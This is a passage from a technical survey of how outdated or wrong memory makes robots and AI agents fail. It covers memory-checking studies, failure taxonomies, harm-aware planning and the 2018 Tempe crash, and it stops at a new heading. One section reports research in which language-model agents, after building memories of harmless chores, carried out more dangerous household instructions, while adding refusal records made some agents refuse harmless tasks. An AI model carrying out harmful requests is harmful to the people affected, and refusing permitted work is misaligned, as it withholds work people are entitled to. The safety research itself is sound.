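A fourth policy, which reused a record only if its similarity score was high enough, broke the floor in 67.1% of trials, almost as often as plain reuse. It consulted the language model about once every two trials, so nearly all the traps had passed its threshold.

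With plain reuse, the robot still inspected its target in 80.4% of trials. Counting only inspections would have hidden most of the danger, which was that the robot could be stranded without power. That matters in a collapsed building, but it is only one of the ways a robot can cause harm.

MemoGuard is about as safe as the language model alone because it mostly uses the language model. It called the model 14.6 times per trial, compared with 18.6 for the policy that always calls it. The checks therefore avoided about a fifth of the calls without making the robot less safe, and they clearly stopped bad reuse. The table covers only missions with traps, so it does not show how often the checks would reject a good record.

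The simulator also makes the checks easier than they would be in a building. It represents the corridors as a graph of places and the connections between them, and each connection is either open or blocked. A real robot would have to recognise a blocked corridor with its sensors and estimate how much battery it would use to drive over rubble. The reduced-battery trap, which depends on estimated battery use, was already the hardest for MemoGuard.

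For an object with a long history, the check on past outcomes would react slowly. Suppose a robot has recorded 300 successful lifts of the empty mug, and the mug is full from then on. If the check requires 80% successes, the robot can fail 75 times and still pass. Counting only recent attempts would make the check react faster. Neither version would detect the problem if the robot counted lifts that spilled coffee as successes.

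### Old routes and old locations

Outdated records can still be useful, because a change often affects only part of them. *MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 100 navigation tasks in a simulated warehouse. A VLM steered the robot using expert demonstrations stored in different forms. The researchers then blocked a passage that the demonstrations used, but always left another route to the goal.

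The results, in percent, were:

| Memory | Success, route open | Success, route blocked | Tried to enter the blocked passage | Succeeded after trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last six steps only | 22.3 | 10.0 | 64.7 | 11.8 |
| Full demonstrations | 48.0 | 28.0 | 71.0 | 30.5 |
| Written summary of places and routes | 44.0 | 17.3 | 80.3 | 15.3 |
| General written advice on navigation | 17.0 | 4.3 | 59.0 | 6.3 |
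| Retrieved episodes | 66.0 | 37.0 | 63.3 | 29.6 |

Each retrieved episode was a short stretch of a demonstration, starting from a view like the current one. The robot's performance with these episodes fell by the most percentage points when the route changed, but it was still far better than with no history. The demonstrations still showed correctly where the goods were, although the passage they showed was out of date.

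A robot with no stored demonstrations tried to enter the blocked passage in 65% of trials, so most of the attempts cannot be attributed to outdated memory. The written summary did seem to make things worse, since a robot using it tried the passage in 80% of trials and rarely recovered afterwards. The simulated robot lost one step when it tried a blocked passage, whereas a real one might hit a shelf. Tang and colleagues also kept the stored memory fixed during the tests, so the robot could not correct the route in it.

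A household robot's history sometimes contains both the correct information and the outdated information it replaced. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, a set of 2,554 simulated household episodes by Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), includes such tasks. For example, the history might show a book on a bed, later in a box and finally on a desk, and the model must then fetch the book. Among models that received the whole history as text, Gemini-3-Flash did best, succeeding in 53.9% of these tasks. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 25.8%.

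Liang and colleagues examined 400 failures of GPT-5.4-mini across all four types of task in the benchmark. Of these, 61.3% began when the model acted on a memory that its own history contradicted. Adding as many earlier camera images as would fit lowered the model's average success on a sample of 800 episodes from 36.6% to 26.2%. Newer models may cope better with long histories, but this result is a reason not to store everything and rely on the model to find the latest entry.

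Replacing old entries also has a drawback. TeleMem, a separate memory system, raised GPT-5.4-mini's success with moved or altered objects from 25.8% to 72.0%. But it lowered success from 19.0% to 4.2% on tasks where the history included a failed attempt, such as pulling at a locked drawer, and the model had to choose a different drawer. Remembering failed attempts matters more for physical properties, because the lock, like the weight of a carton, was not visible in the image and the robot had learned of it only by trying. Liang and colleagues' own system, which stores objects, events and scenes separately, did better than GPT-5.4-mini alone on both groups of tasks, at 58.1% and 44.1%.

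### Failing to see an object

When a robot returns to where it remembers an object being and does not find it, it has some evidence that its record is outdated. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues, November 2026) found that this evidence can be worthless. The study used a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with cameras, and a vision-language model (VLM) that judged whether a named object was in view.

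The VLM never reported an object that was not there, but it missed a third of the objects in the images. It overlooked a blue office chair in 10 of 15 images and a red stool in 10 of 16, but found an orange traffic cone in all 16.

The robot then left and returned to each of eight viewpoints six times, with the object in plain sight. In 90% of cases, the VLM gave the same answer as on the previous visit. If the visits had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Finally, the researchers took the objects away and repeated the visits. From the three viewpoints for the blue chair, the VLM reported six misses out of six both when the chair was there and when it was gone.

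Bayes' rule shows how badly a robot can go wrong here. Suppose it is 95% sure that the chair is in place and assumes that the VLM misses a visible object one time in three, independently on each visit. Six misses in a row would then have a probability of $(1/3)^6 = 1/729$ if the chair were present:

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{six misses}) = \frac{0.95 \times \frac{1}{729}}{0.95 \times \frac{1}{729} + 0.05 \times 1} \approx 2.5\%$$

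The robot would be almost certain that the chair had gone. But if the VLM always misses this chair from this spot, six misses are equally likely whether or not the chair is there, and the robot should remain 95% sure that it is. An established method that the researchers adapted reached 2.9% in both cases.

Changing the number of misses required to discard a record did not solve the problem. Discarding a record after one to three misses removed all eight outdated records but kept only three of the eight valid ones. Waiting for six misses kept five valid records but still lost all three for the chair. Looking at the chair from clearly different positions did not prevent this loss, nor did rewording the question or showing the VLM an earlier picture of the chair.

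Shrote and colleagues therefore stopped trying to determine whether the object was still there and gave their robot a new rule. After one failed visit, the robot stops using the record as a destination and explores elsewhere, but it keeps the record and restores it if the object turns up. In three test situations with a stool that had been removed, a robot that forgot its earlier failed visit chose the old location every time, and a robot with the new rule never did. All three situations followed the same earlier visit. Each test ended once the robot chose a destination, so the tests do not show that the rule helps it find objects faster.

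This rule is sensible for a record that sends the robot somewhere, but bad for a warning. If a robot remembers a spill on the kitchen floor and then fails to see it, dropping the warning after one look could make it drive through the water. It is safer for the robot to keep acting on a warning until it has good evidence that the danger is over.

### Turning episodes into tested rules

Instead of repeating a single episode, a robot can look for a rule that explains many of them. *PhysMem*, published by Li, You and colleagues (2026) in February, does this for a VLM planner without changing the model's weights. It works in a loop:

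1. After each action, the system stores what the robot saw, what it did and whether it worked. It gives priority to outcomes that contradict the rules then in use.
2. It groups similar episodes, and a VLM proposes a hypothesis for each group, such as "avoid fast pushes near obstacles".
3. The planner receives the hypothesis with a label that marks it as unproven. Later attempts at the same kind of action raise or lower the system's confidence in it.
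4. The system promotes the hypothesis to a rule once its confidence reaches 0.8, at least three episodes support it and it has been right at least 85% of the time. It drops a hypothesis when confidence falls to 0.3 and at least two episodes contradict it.

Each rule also loses 0.5% of its importance per episode unless new evidence supports it, so an unsupported rule loses half its importance after about 138 episodes. This is the same constant-rate model, with time measured in episodes instead of days.

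One of the real tasks was to stack stones into a tower. After three towers had stood on the largest stone available, the system proposed always using the largest stone as the base, whatever its surface. All three stones happened to have good grip. Later the robot chose a large stone with smooth paint, and the next stone slid off. The system dropped the hypothesis and eventually adopted a better one, which was to choose a large, flat stone with the most grip. Across all tasks, it dropped 87 of 281 hypotheses in this way.

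Li and colleagues compared kinds of memory in a simulated task where a robot arm inserts bricks in the right order. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Memory | 2–3 bricks | 4–5 bricks | 6–8 bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 53 | 28 |
| Most similar episodes, used directly | 48 | 23 | 8 |
| Episodes that a VLM judged relevant | 85 | 53 | 19 |
| Rules without the testing step | 85 | 64 | 27 |
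| Tested rules | 89 | 76 | 39 |

On the medium task, retrieving similar episodes cut success from 53% with no memory to 23%, while using tested rules instead raised it to 76%. Untested rules reached 64%, so about half of the improvement over no memory came from testing. On the hardest task, untested rules were no better than having no memory.

The 23% is strong evidence that a similar episode can be a bad guide, but it does not measure the effect of outdated knowledge, since the bricks behaved the same way throughout. The old episodes misled the planner because the bricks are rarely arranged exactly as before, and a different brick may be in the way.

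Another experiment did change the physics. The robot had learned to push a soccer ball past obstacles and now had to do the same with a tennis ball, which has more friction, and a plastic ball, which has less. The researchers tried every combination of keeping the old rules and learning during the new trials:

| Old rules | Learning during the trials | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 of 10 | 1.6 |
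| No | Yes | 2 of 10 | 5.5 |
| Yes | No | 1 of 10 | 2.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 of 10 | 7.1 |

With the old rules alone, the number of successes stayed the same and the score rose slightly, perhaps because advice such as slowing down near obstacles suits any ball. These trials therefore do not show that old rules do harm once conditions change, which is what Li and colleagues argue. New learning seems to have helped more, but each row has only ten trials. If the first and last setups were equally good, chance alone would still split the five successes four to one, or more unevenly, about 30% of the time.

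The experiments also measured success, not safety. A ball that rolls too far harms nobody, so the robot could safely test a wrong rule until it failed twice. With a mug of hot coffee, the same testing would cause two spills. An unsafe rule can also pass the test. If 5% of mugs are full, there is an 86% chance that the first three are all empty, which would give "lift mugs quickly" the three supporting episodes it needs.

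### Harmless experience and unsafe requests

Even accurate, up-to-date records can make a robot less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models build a memory of harmless tasks, such as chores in a simulated household. They then gave the models dangerous instructions and counted how often the models carried them out. The models' weights stayed the same, and each model received a few retrieved records along with the new instruction.

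All seven models carried out more of the dangerous household instructions after gaining experience than before. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase, from 24.5% to 36.4%, and Qwen3-235B had the smallest, from 25.3% to 28.6%.

Long inputs can also make language models less reliable, so the researchers replaced the records with extra instructions of the same length. In a version of the test where memory grew during use, real records raised GPT-4o's figure to 27.9%, while the extra instructions raised it only to 23.4%. For the other four models compared, the extra instructions lowered the figure or left it roughly unchanged. The content of the records therefore caused most of the change.

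Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the contents of the records. The recorded tasks were all worth doing, so the records describe how to get things done and include no case where the right choice was to stop. A record of lighting a stove is harmless in itself, but it can lead a model to light one where it should not. The rule "carry out the request" had an unstated condition, that the request is safe, which was always met during learning.

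Part of the increase has a less worrying cause. The researchers examined household cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and attributed 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, to the records teaching the model the correct output format. In these cases, the model had previously failed to carry out the instruction because it got the format wrong, and experience made it better at harmful and harmless tasks alike.

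The models date from 2025 or earlier and did not control physical robots. The instructions were also dangerous from the start, unlike an everyday request that has become dangerous because a mug is full. Adding records of refusals to the memory limited the increase, but in tests on web tasks it also made GPT-4o complete fewer harmless tasks. This is probably because the model retrieves refusals by similarity too, and a harmless request can closely resemble one that it was right to refuse.

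## How these failures are classified

When a robot spills a full mug, the fault could lie in its training data, memory, sensors or movements. Researchers have published several schemes for sorting such failures, most of them in 2026. The same failure can fall into quite different classes, because some schemes sort by what was wrong inside the robot and others by what an observer would see on a recording.

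### Sorting by what went wrong inside the robot

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, divide a decision made with a world model into six stages and look for the stage where the first error occurred. The table applies their stages to the spilled coffee:

| Stage | How the spill could begin there |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The training data contained no full mugs |
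| State and memory | The robot's memory still lists the mug as empty |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that the coffee will stay in the mug during a sharp turn |
| Evaluation and planning | The model predicts a spill, but the planner attaches no cost to it |
| Action and control | The plan is a slow carry, but the arm jerks |
| Feedback and update | An earlier spill went into the log as a success |

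An error at one stage often causes errors at later ones. Wang and colleagues count only the earliest error as the source, and they leave the source unresolved if the evidence does not show which error came first.

Within the state and memory stage, this classification separates stale beliefs from state aliasing, in which the robot can't tell different states apart, as with look-alike objects. A stale belief was correct when the robot stored it, but the world has since changed and no new observation has corrected it.

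Their October survey also grades the evidence for each claim in two ways. One grade describes what a study tested: the world model itself, a neighbouring component, or a complete system in which the model's contribution is unclear. Background sources have their own grade. The other describes how far the results extend, from predictions to plans, behaviour and sustained operation. By these standards, the evidence on stale memory is limited. The studies they reviewed measured predictions and behaviour in tests, but none established that memory had drifted in a deployed world-model system and led to harm.

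Rostamnia and colleagues instead classify failures by how the robot's knowledge came to differ from reality, using the classes abstraction, incompleteness, inaccuracy and drift. They put sensors that contradict each other, give unreliable readings or stop working in a separate category. A robot with a working laser scanner but an old map therefore has a knowledge problem rather than a perception problem.

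The position paper *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, from October, starts from a protection, such as "do not break the pitcher", and describes three ways to lose it:

- **Wrong constraint.** The robot misses a property or relationship that matters. For example, it moves a lamp without touching the pitcher beside it, but the lamp's cord is caught around the pitcher's handle.
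- **Stale or missing evidence.** The robot has the right rule but applies it using information that is out of date or that it never confirmed.
- **Lost recovery.** The robot recognises the danger too late to respond safely.

The household cases in the paper are thought experiments, but the paper also cites one physical test that supports the first category. In 30 trials, a four-legged robot inferred safety rules from camera images. Its remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing a boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

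### Sorting by what an observer can see

*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), November's largest scheme of this kind, collects 124,354 simulated runs of the vision-language-action model π0.5. It defines 36 types of failure, such as an object slipping from the grip or an obstacle blocking a movement. Another 15 labels describe what remains undone at a checkpoint, and three more describe whether the robot recovered. Annotators label only what the images and sensor data support, and may enter a cause only as a hypothesis or as unknown.

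This restriction makes the labels fairly consistent. Two people who independently labelled the same runs agreed 92.5% of the time, and labels from Google's Gemini matched the final human version 82.2% of the time. But the restriction also means that a full mug and a bottle that was always heavy get the same label if both slip.

A scheme meant to classify failures by cause can describe symptoms instead. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eight robotics experts to find the causes of failure in 500 recordings of simulated household tasks. Several of the resulting ten categories, including "collision" and "grasp failure", describe what the recordings show rather than why the robot failed. The robot often picked up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet where the objects belonged. Rasouli and colleagues classify this as confusion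 about the order of steps, but it is also an unmet precondition.

Thierauf and Scheutz's *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* connects failures to the plans of robots that must handle them far from any engineer. Its scheme describes each failure by its cause (hardware, software, environment or human error), the condition under which it occurs, and its effect on the mission. The scheme was developed from reports on the Sentry, a deep-sea research vehicle. On one dive, an external methane sensor created uneven drag, which made the Sentry hard to control above 0.6 m/s and caused it to wander off its survey lines. Knowing that the problem occurred above this speed was enough to suggest a remedy, and the operators limited the following surveys to 0.6 m/s.

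Of 445 deployments, 192 departed from the plan, but only 24 ended in an aborted mission. Two language models sorted the reports and fully agreed on 68% of them, and Thierauf and Scheutz settled the rest by hand. The 68% is not directly comparable with the agreement between people in *RoboFailAtlas*, but causes are plausibly harder to label than visible events. Thierauf and Scheutz point out that establishing a cause usually requires access to the running system, which a written report can't provide.

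### Six cases under five schemes

The differences are easier to see when every scheme has to classify the same cases:

- **Filled mug.** The mug was empty whenever the robot lifted it before. It now holds coffee that the camera cannot see.
- **Hot burner.** The robot has often wiped this burner when it was cold. The burner is now off but still hot, and the robot cannot measure temperature.
- **Locked drawer.** The drawer opened yesterday, but someone has since locked it. The lock is not visible.
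- **Heavier bottle.** The bottle has always been heavy and looks identical to the light ones the robot knows. The robot has never lifted it.
- **Blocked route.** Boxes now stand in plain view in a corridor that the robot remembers as clear.
- **Dirty cloth.** A new request interrupted the robot while it was rinsing paint from a cloth. Its log says "cleaned", and the cloth's folds hide the paint.

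The cloth example comes from the open-world safety paper, and the blocked corridor resembles an example of drift from Rostamnia and colleagues. The other entries in the table apply the published definitions. "Visible event" refers to the labels in *RoboFailAtlas*, and the last column gives the cause according to the underwater-vehicle scheme.

| Case | Open-world safety | World-model stages | Adaptation needs | Visible event | Underwater-vehicle cause |
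|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled mug | Wrong constraint or stale evidence | Data gap or stale memory | Drift | Slip, or a spill if a rule forbids it | Environment or software |
| Hot burner | Wrong constraint | Aliasing | Incompleteness or drift | None without an explicit rule | None if the plan goes as expected |
| Locked drawer | Stale evidence | Aliasing or stale memory | Drift | Blocked motion | Environment |
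| Heavier bottle | Wrong constraint | Aliasing | Inaccuracy | Slip | Environment or software |
| Blocked route | Stale evidence | Stale memory | Drift | Blocked motion | Environment |
| Dirty cloth | Missing evidence | Wrong entry in the log | Inaccuracy | Missing prerequisite, if the task requires a clean cloth | Software |

The schemes agree most on the blocked route. Those that sort failures by knowledge all classify the robot's information as outdated, and the visible event matches what happened. In MemoGuard, Bhattacharjya and colleagues sort memory traps by which check they fail, so the label for a trap that fails the route check also explains the problem.

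The locked drawer fits two classes in Wang and colleagues' scheme, because the robot's memory from yesterday is out of date and a locked drawer looks the same as an unlocked one in the current image. Their rule about the earliest stage does not determine which class applies, since both errors belong to the same stage. The rule does help classify the filled mug, but only if someone knows whether the training data included full mugs.

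The open-world safety paper puts missing evidence and stale evidence in the same class, which therefore includes both the dirty cloth and the blocked route. But the robot's information about the route was once correct, while its entry about the cloth was wrong from the start. This difference matters because deleting old records would eventually remove the outdated route information but would not remove a false entry made five minutes ago.

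No scheme based on visible events classifies the hot burner case well. If the robot wipes the burner and nothing catches fire, the recording shows a success. The closest labels in *RoboFailAtlas*, such as prohibited contact, apply only when the task includes an explicit rule. Thierauf and Scheutz count departures from the plan and judge severity by the effect on the task. A robot that scalds someone but still delivers the mug would therefore be rated a less severe failure than one that gives up without hurting anyone. That ranking is reasonable for a vehicle alone on the seabed, but not for a kitchen robot that works near people.

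The adaptation scheme works least well for look-alike objects. The heavier bottle falls under inaccuracy, because a wrong mass estimate is a standard example of that category. That label suggests correcting the estimate, but the corrected estimate would be wrong for the light bottles. The perception category doesn't fit either, because the camera is working properly and doesn't measure weight.

### Changed properties, unmet preconditions and look-alikes

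In many experiments, researchers make an object heavier, close a container, or show the robot two objects that it can't tell apart. These experiments are useful and match a simpler division of failures into changed properties, unmet preconditions and look-alike objects, but these three are not separate classes of failure.

The filled mug and the locked drawer each belong to all three classes. The mug's mass has changed, the quick lift requires an empty mug, and a full mug looks the same as an empty one from the side. The classes overlap because they describe different aspects of a case. A changed property concerns change over time, a precondition concerns what an action requires, and a look-alike concerns what the sensors can distinguish.

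*RoboAda* shows the overlap especially clearly because its simulated objects become heavier without changing in appearance. A policy with no memory receives the same images whether someone has filled a carton or swapped it for a heavier one, so the two cases are equivalent for it. A robot that keeps records of individual objects has to tell them apart to correct the right record.

Calling a case an unmet precondition also does little to distinguish it from the others, because in a broad sense all six cases involve a precondition: the mug has to be empty, the burner cold, the drawer unlocked, the bottle light, the route clear and the cloth clean. *COMMET* (2025), a system for handling conflicts that people create during household tasks, has a similarly broad class. It groups a closed door and a full container as "object state" conflicts, although a robot can usually see that a door is closed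 but may have to lift a container to tell that it is full.

### Two questions that separate most cases

Without preconditions, two useful differences remain. One is whether the knowledge was ever true of this particular object. The other is whether the robot's present sensors could reveal that it is wrong now. Together they sort the six cases as follows:

| | Sensors could reveal the difference | Sensors could not |
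|---|---|---|
| **Once true of this object** | Blocked route | Filled mug, hot burner, locked drawer |
| **Never true of this object** | A cloth recorded as clean, with paint showing | Heavier bottle, folded dirty cloth |

A robot's general knowledge can be right while its belief about a particular object is wrong. The rule that bottles of a certain kind are light may still be right 95% of the time, even though it was never right about the heavier bottle. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a paper on robots that share control with a person, makes a related distinction between general knowledge (apples can be picked up) and specific knowledge about the current scene. It uses this distinction to find where the person's idea of what the robot can do differs from the robot's own.

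Whether knowledge was ever true also affects what a robot should conclude from new evidence. Suppose it knows that exactly one of two identical-looking bottles is heavy, but not which. It then lifts the left one, which is heavy. If nobody has touched the bottles, the right one must be light, but if someone has just filled the left one, the right one may be heavy too.

Logicians call these two ways of changing one's mind revision and update. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* describes revision as learning about a world whose state stays the same. *Compositional Belief Update* (2014) describes update as learning that the world is no longer as it was when the knowledge was stored. With H for heavy, L for light and the left bottle first, the robot initially considers two states possible, HL and LH. Finding the left bottle heavy changes them in different ways:

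$$\text{revision: } \{HL, LH\} \rightarrow \{HL\}$$

$$\text{update: } \{HL, LH\} \rightarrow \{HL, HH\}$$

Suppose a robot knows that one of two bottles is heavy and the other is light, but not which, and then learns that the left one is heavy. Revision removes the state that contradicts the new fact, in which the left bottle is light and the right one is heavy. Update, in a well-known method called the Possible Models Approach, changes each state as little as necessary to make the new fact true, so that same state becomes one in which both bottles are heavy. If the left bottle is heavy because somebody has filled it, the right one may be heavy too. A robot that uses revision will still be certain that the right bottle is light, and may drop it.

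A robot may be able to detect more with its sensors if it is allowed to touch things. A gentle pull reveals the lock on the drawer, and unfolding the cloth may reveal the paint. However, the robot cannot learn the burner's temperature by looking or pushing unless it has a suitable sensor.

Some failures lie outside both questions. In the tests by Farag and colleagues, planners received correct information about hazards and still produced dangerous plans. Their knowledge was neither outdated nor hidden, so the fault was in evaluation and planning. A robot may also know that the mug is full but notice a person too late to stop safely. The open-world safety paper classifies this as lost recovery.

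### What depends on the label

How a failure is classified affects which repair an engineer tries. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why a robot's skill may stop working. If the robot has forgotten the skill, it needs retraining. If it still has the skill but cannot retrieve it, engineers should repair the retrieval. If physical conditions have changed, the skill needs recalibration. Retraining a robot whose retrieval is broken could take weeks of demonstrations without fixing the fault.

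When a record was once true and the sensors can check it, the obvious fix is to check each entry before using it. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested this with VLM agents that had stored maps of a simulated area containing lethal cells. In the main test with GPT-4o, agents that trusted outdated entries died in 74.4% of runs, compared with 28.0% for agents with no memory. For all four models tested, checking individual entries was safer than trusting the whole memory. A filter given correct information about which entries were outdated raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points. The robot with the filled mug has no such information and cannot get it by looking at the outside of the mug again.

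Hidden changes need a repair based on what happens when the robot acts. *LeMémoire* (2026) describes a world model that uses stored observations to work out how objects currently behave. If those observations predate a change, the model can plan with the wrong physics, so the paper suggests clearing the memory when recent prediction errors rise. This makes sense for a mug that has become heavy, but it could cause problems with two look-alike bottles that behave differently. Errors would rise each time the robot switched bottles, and it would keep deleting records that were correct for the bottle it had just put down.

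Hidden changes also differ in how they can be repaired. The method in *RoboAda* adjusts how a robot carries out a plan but doesn't change the plan. It could help with the heavier mug, although only simulations support this so far. The locked drawer is beyond its reach because the robot needs a new plan, such as finding a key or using another drawer. Liang and colleagues found that a memory system can help a model keep track of moved objects but make it worse at avoiding locked drawers.

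A good test varies only the factor that the label identifies. For the dirty cloth, the open-world safety paper proposes showing the robot the same final scene whether the cleaning was verified, interrupted, or only recorded as complete. Researchers would use washable paint as the dirt and measure how much of it the robot transferred to white fabric. Putting similar cloths nearby would show whether the robot remembered which one was dirty.

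Running several trials in a chosen order can show whether a robot fails because an object has changed or because two objects look alike, which a single trial with a heavy bottle cannot show. If an experimenter fills a bottle and leaves it full, a robot that relies on its latest lift will fail once and then do well. If the experimenter switches at random between a full and an empty bottle that look the same, the latest lift doesn't help the robot predict the weight of the next bottle.

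An investigator also needs to know whether the wrong knowledge affected the decision. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a comparison that matters for safety, such as which plan is safest or whether a plan is feasible:

$$C_{\text{test}} \neq C_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ lists the results of the relevant comparisons under a reference model, and $C_{\text{test}}$ lists them under the model being investigated. Both lists cover the same situation and the same set of possible plans.

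By the earlier grip calculation, a robot that always grips with 3 N per finger can hold the simulated mug if it weighs up to 254 g when dry or 127 g when wet. The full mug weighs 186 g. If the robot has the full mug recorded as empty, its grip looks sufficient in both cases but is sufficient only when the mug is dry. The wrong mass could therefore explain why a wet mug slipped, but not a dry one. An investigator who finds this error after a dry mug has slipped should keep looking for a cause, perhaps a worn gripper pad or a movement that was too fast.

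## How wrong knowledge leads to accidents

A robot can hold wrong information about an object for years without hurting anyone, because several other things must also go wrong before the mistake causes an accident. For example, if its memory lists a full mug as empty but the mug stays on the table, nothing spills.

### From a wrong belief to an injury

For the mug, the chain could run like this:

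1. The robot believes that the mug is empty, but it holds hot coffee.
2. The robot chooses a quick lift and a short route past someone sitting at the table.
3. The grip is too weak for the load, and the mug starts to slip.
4. The robot does not recover in time. A mug that leaves the gripper 0.9 m above the floor lands 0.43 seconds later.
5. The coffee hits the person.

The later steps are much the same whether the mug itself has changed, an action's precondition no longer holds or the robot has mistaken one object for another. The chance of an injury is the chance of the wrong belief multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the ones before it. With invented figures of 1%, 50%, 10%, 50% and 20%, that gives

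$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.00005$$

or one burn in 20,000 lifts. Halving any of the five numbers halves the burns, so engineers can prevent accidents without correcting the belief. But one wrong belief can raise several of the numbers together. A robot that takes the mug for empty grips it too lightly, has no reason to keep it away from people, and may not watch for a spill.

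### Energy, people and whether stopping is safe

The energy involved sets an upper limit on the damage, and with household objects that energy is often in a form other than movement, such as heat. A 600 g mug that falls 1 m hits the floor with about 6 joules, while the 250 g of coffee in it gives off about 47,000 joules as it cools from 80 °C to skin temperature. Only part of that heat would reach anyone's skin, but it can be enough to injure someone even in a slow, gentle spill, and limits on contact force do not protect against it. By comparison, a two-tonne car at 39 mph carries about 300,000 joules of kinetic energy.

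A spill that only needs cleaning up on an empty floor could put a toddler in hospital. Stopping may not limit the damage. An arm that freezes with the mug upright is fairly safe, but one that freezes with the mug tilted keeps pouring, and a car that stops in a freeway lane can cause a collision. Choosing a safe way to stop requires physical knowledge, so the wrong knowledge that caused the problem can also spoil the emergency response. For example, a robot that wrongly treats the mug as empty might put it down fast and spill more.

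Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, turned some of this into a number that a robot can use when it plans a movement. They assume that some failure will happen and ask what it would hit. The impact at time $t$ is

$$I_t = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} P_t(x_t, e_i, r_j \mid F)\; S(e_i, r_j)$$

Here $r_j$ is a part of the robot that could do harm (its body, the object it carries, or that object's contents), and $e_i$ is a person or thing nearby. $P_t$ is the probability that $r_j$ harms $e_i$ if a failure $F$ happens while the robot is in position $x_t$, and $S$ is the severity of that harm. The planner adds up the impact along the whole path, multiplies the total by a weight and adds the cost of moving. A robot carrying hot water down a corridor would hold the bottle on the side away from a passer-by, if the detour adds little to that cost.

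They tested the measure in FailBench, their simulator for robot failures such as loose joints, noisy sensors and broken grippers. The test used only one type of failure, in which the arm drops the object it is carrying. They estimated $P_t$ from the overlap between the object and the things below it, seen from above. Severity was 10 for some objects on the table and 2 for the others. An arm then followed each of four paths 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop each time. The last two columns add the cost of moving to the predicted and the observed safety cost:

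| Path | Cost of moving | Predicted safety cost | Observed safety cost | Total, predicted | Total, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 | 1.91 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 | 1.71 | 6.88 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 | 1.72 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 | 2.19 | 2.23 |

The predictions matched the simulations less well than Nguyen and colleagues suggest when they describe the two as generally in line. The measure did identify the safest path and the most dangerous one, but on paths 1 and 2 the observed cost was 10 and 13 times the prediction, even though most runs had no drop, which should have made the observed costs lower than predicted. A planner that minimised the predicted total would therefore choose path 2, which turned out worst, instead of path 3, which had the lowest observed total. The predictions may have been too low because a dropped object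 can bounce or roll into things that were not beneath it. Luck may also have played a part, since there were only about 15 drops per path.

The experiment did not include wrong beliefs. The measure depends on the robot knowing what each object is, what it is made of and how easily it breaks, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that robots rarely know this. Suppose a dropped mug has a 30% chance of hitting a person at the table if the robot takes the short route past them, and a 5% chance if it takes a longer route, which adds 1 to the score. If the robot thinks the mug is empty and uses a severity of 2, the short route scores 0.6 and the long one 1.1, so it takes the short route. If the mug actually holds hot coffee and the severity is 10, the scores are 3.0 and 1.5, so the robot should take the long route. The robot's mistake about the mug makes a drop more likely and leads it to carry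 the mug past the person.

### The 2018 death in Tempe

The best-documented case is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had made of her. The table follows the data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

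| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the same two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
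| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path partly from what that kind of object usually does. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually travel along it, so when the system classified her as one of these, it expected her to do the same. Each time it changed the classification, it also discarded her earlier positions and started again as if she were a new object, even though she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

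These errors used up the time for a safe stop. Under the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car needed about 41 m to stop from 44 mph. It was still at least that far from her until a little over two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected her. By the time the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop within those limits. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, it sounded a warning and planned only a gradual slowdown before the car hit her at 39 mph. The system was designed not to use maximum braking if that would only soften a crash.

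The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent much of the drive looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and weak state oversight. It separately found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

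Misapplied object knowledge therefore physically contributed to the crash, although the formal statement of cause does not list it separately. The assumption about where people cross was incomplete from the start rather than outdated, since nothing about pedestrians had changed. The system also discarded observations that were still valid, which is the opposite of a memory trap. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid the collision.

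### The produce plant in South Korea

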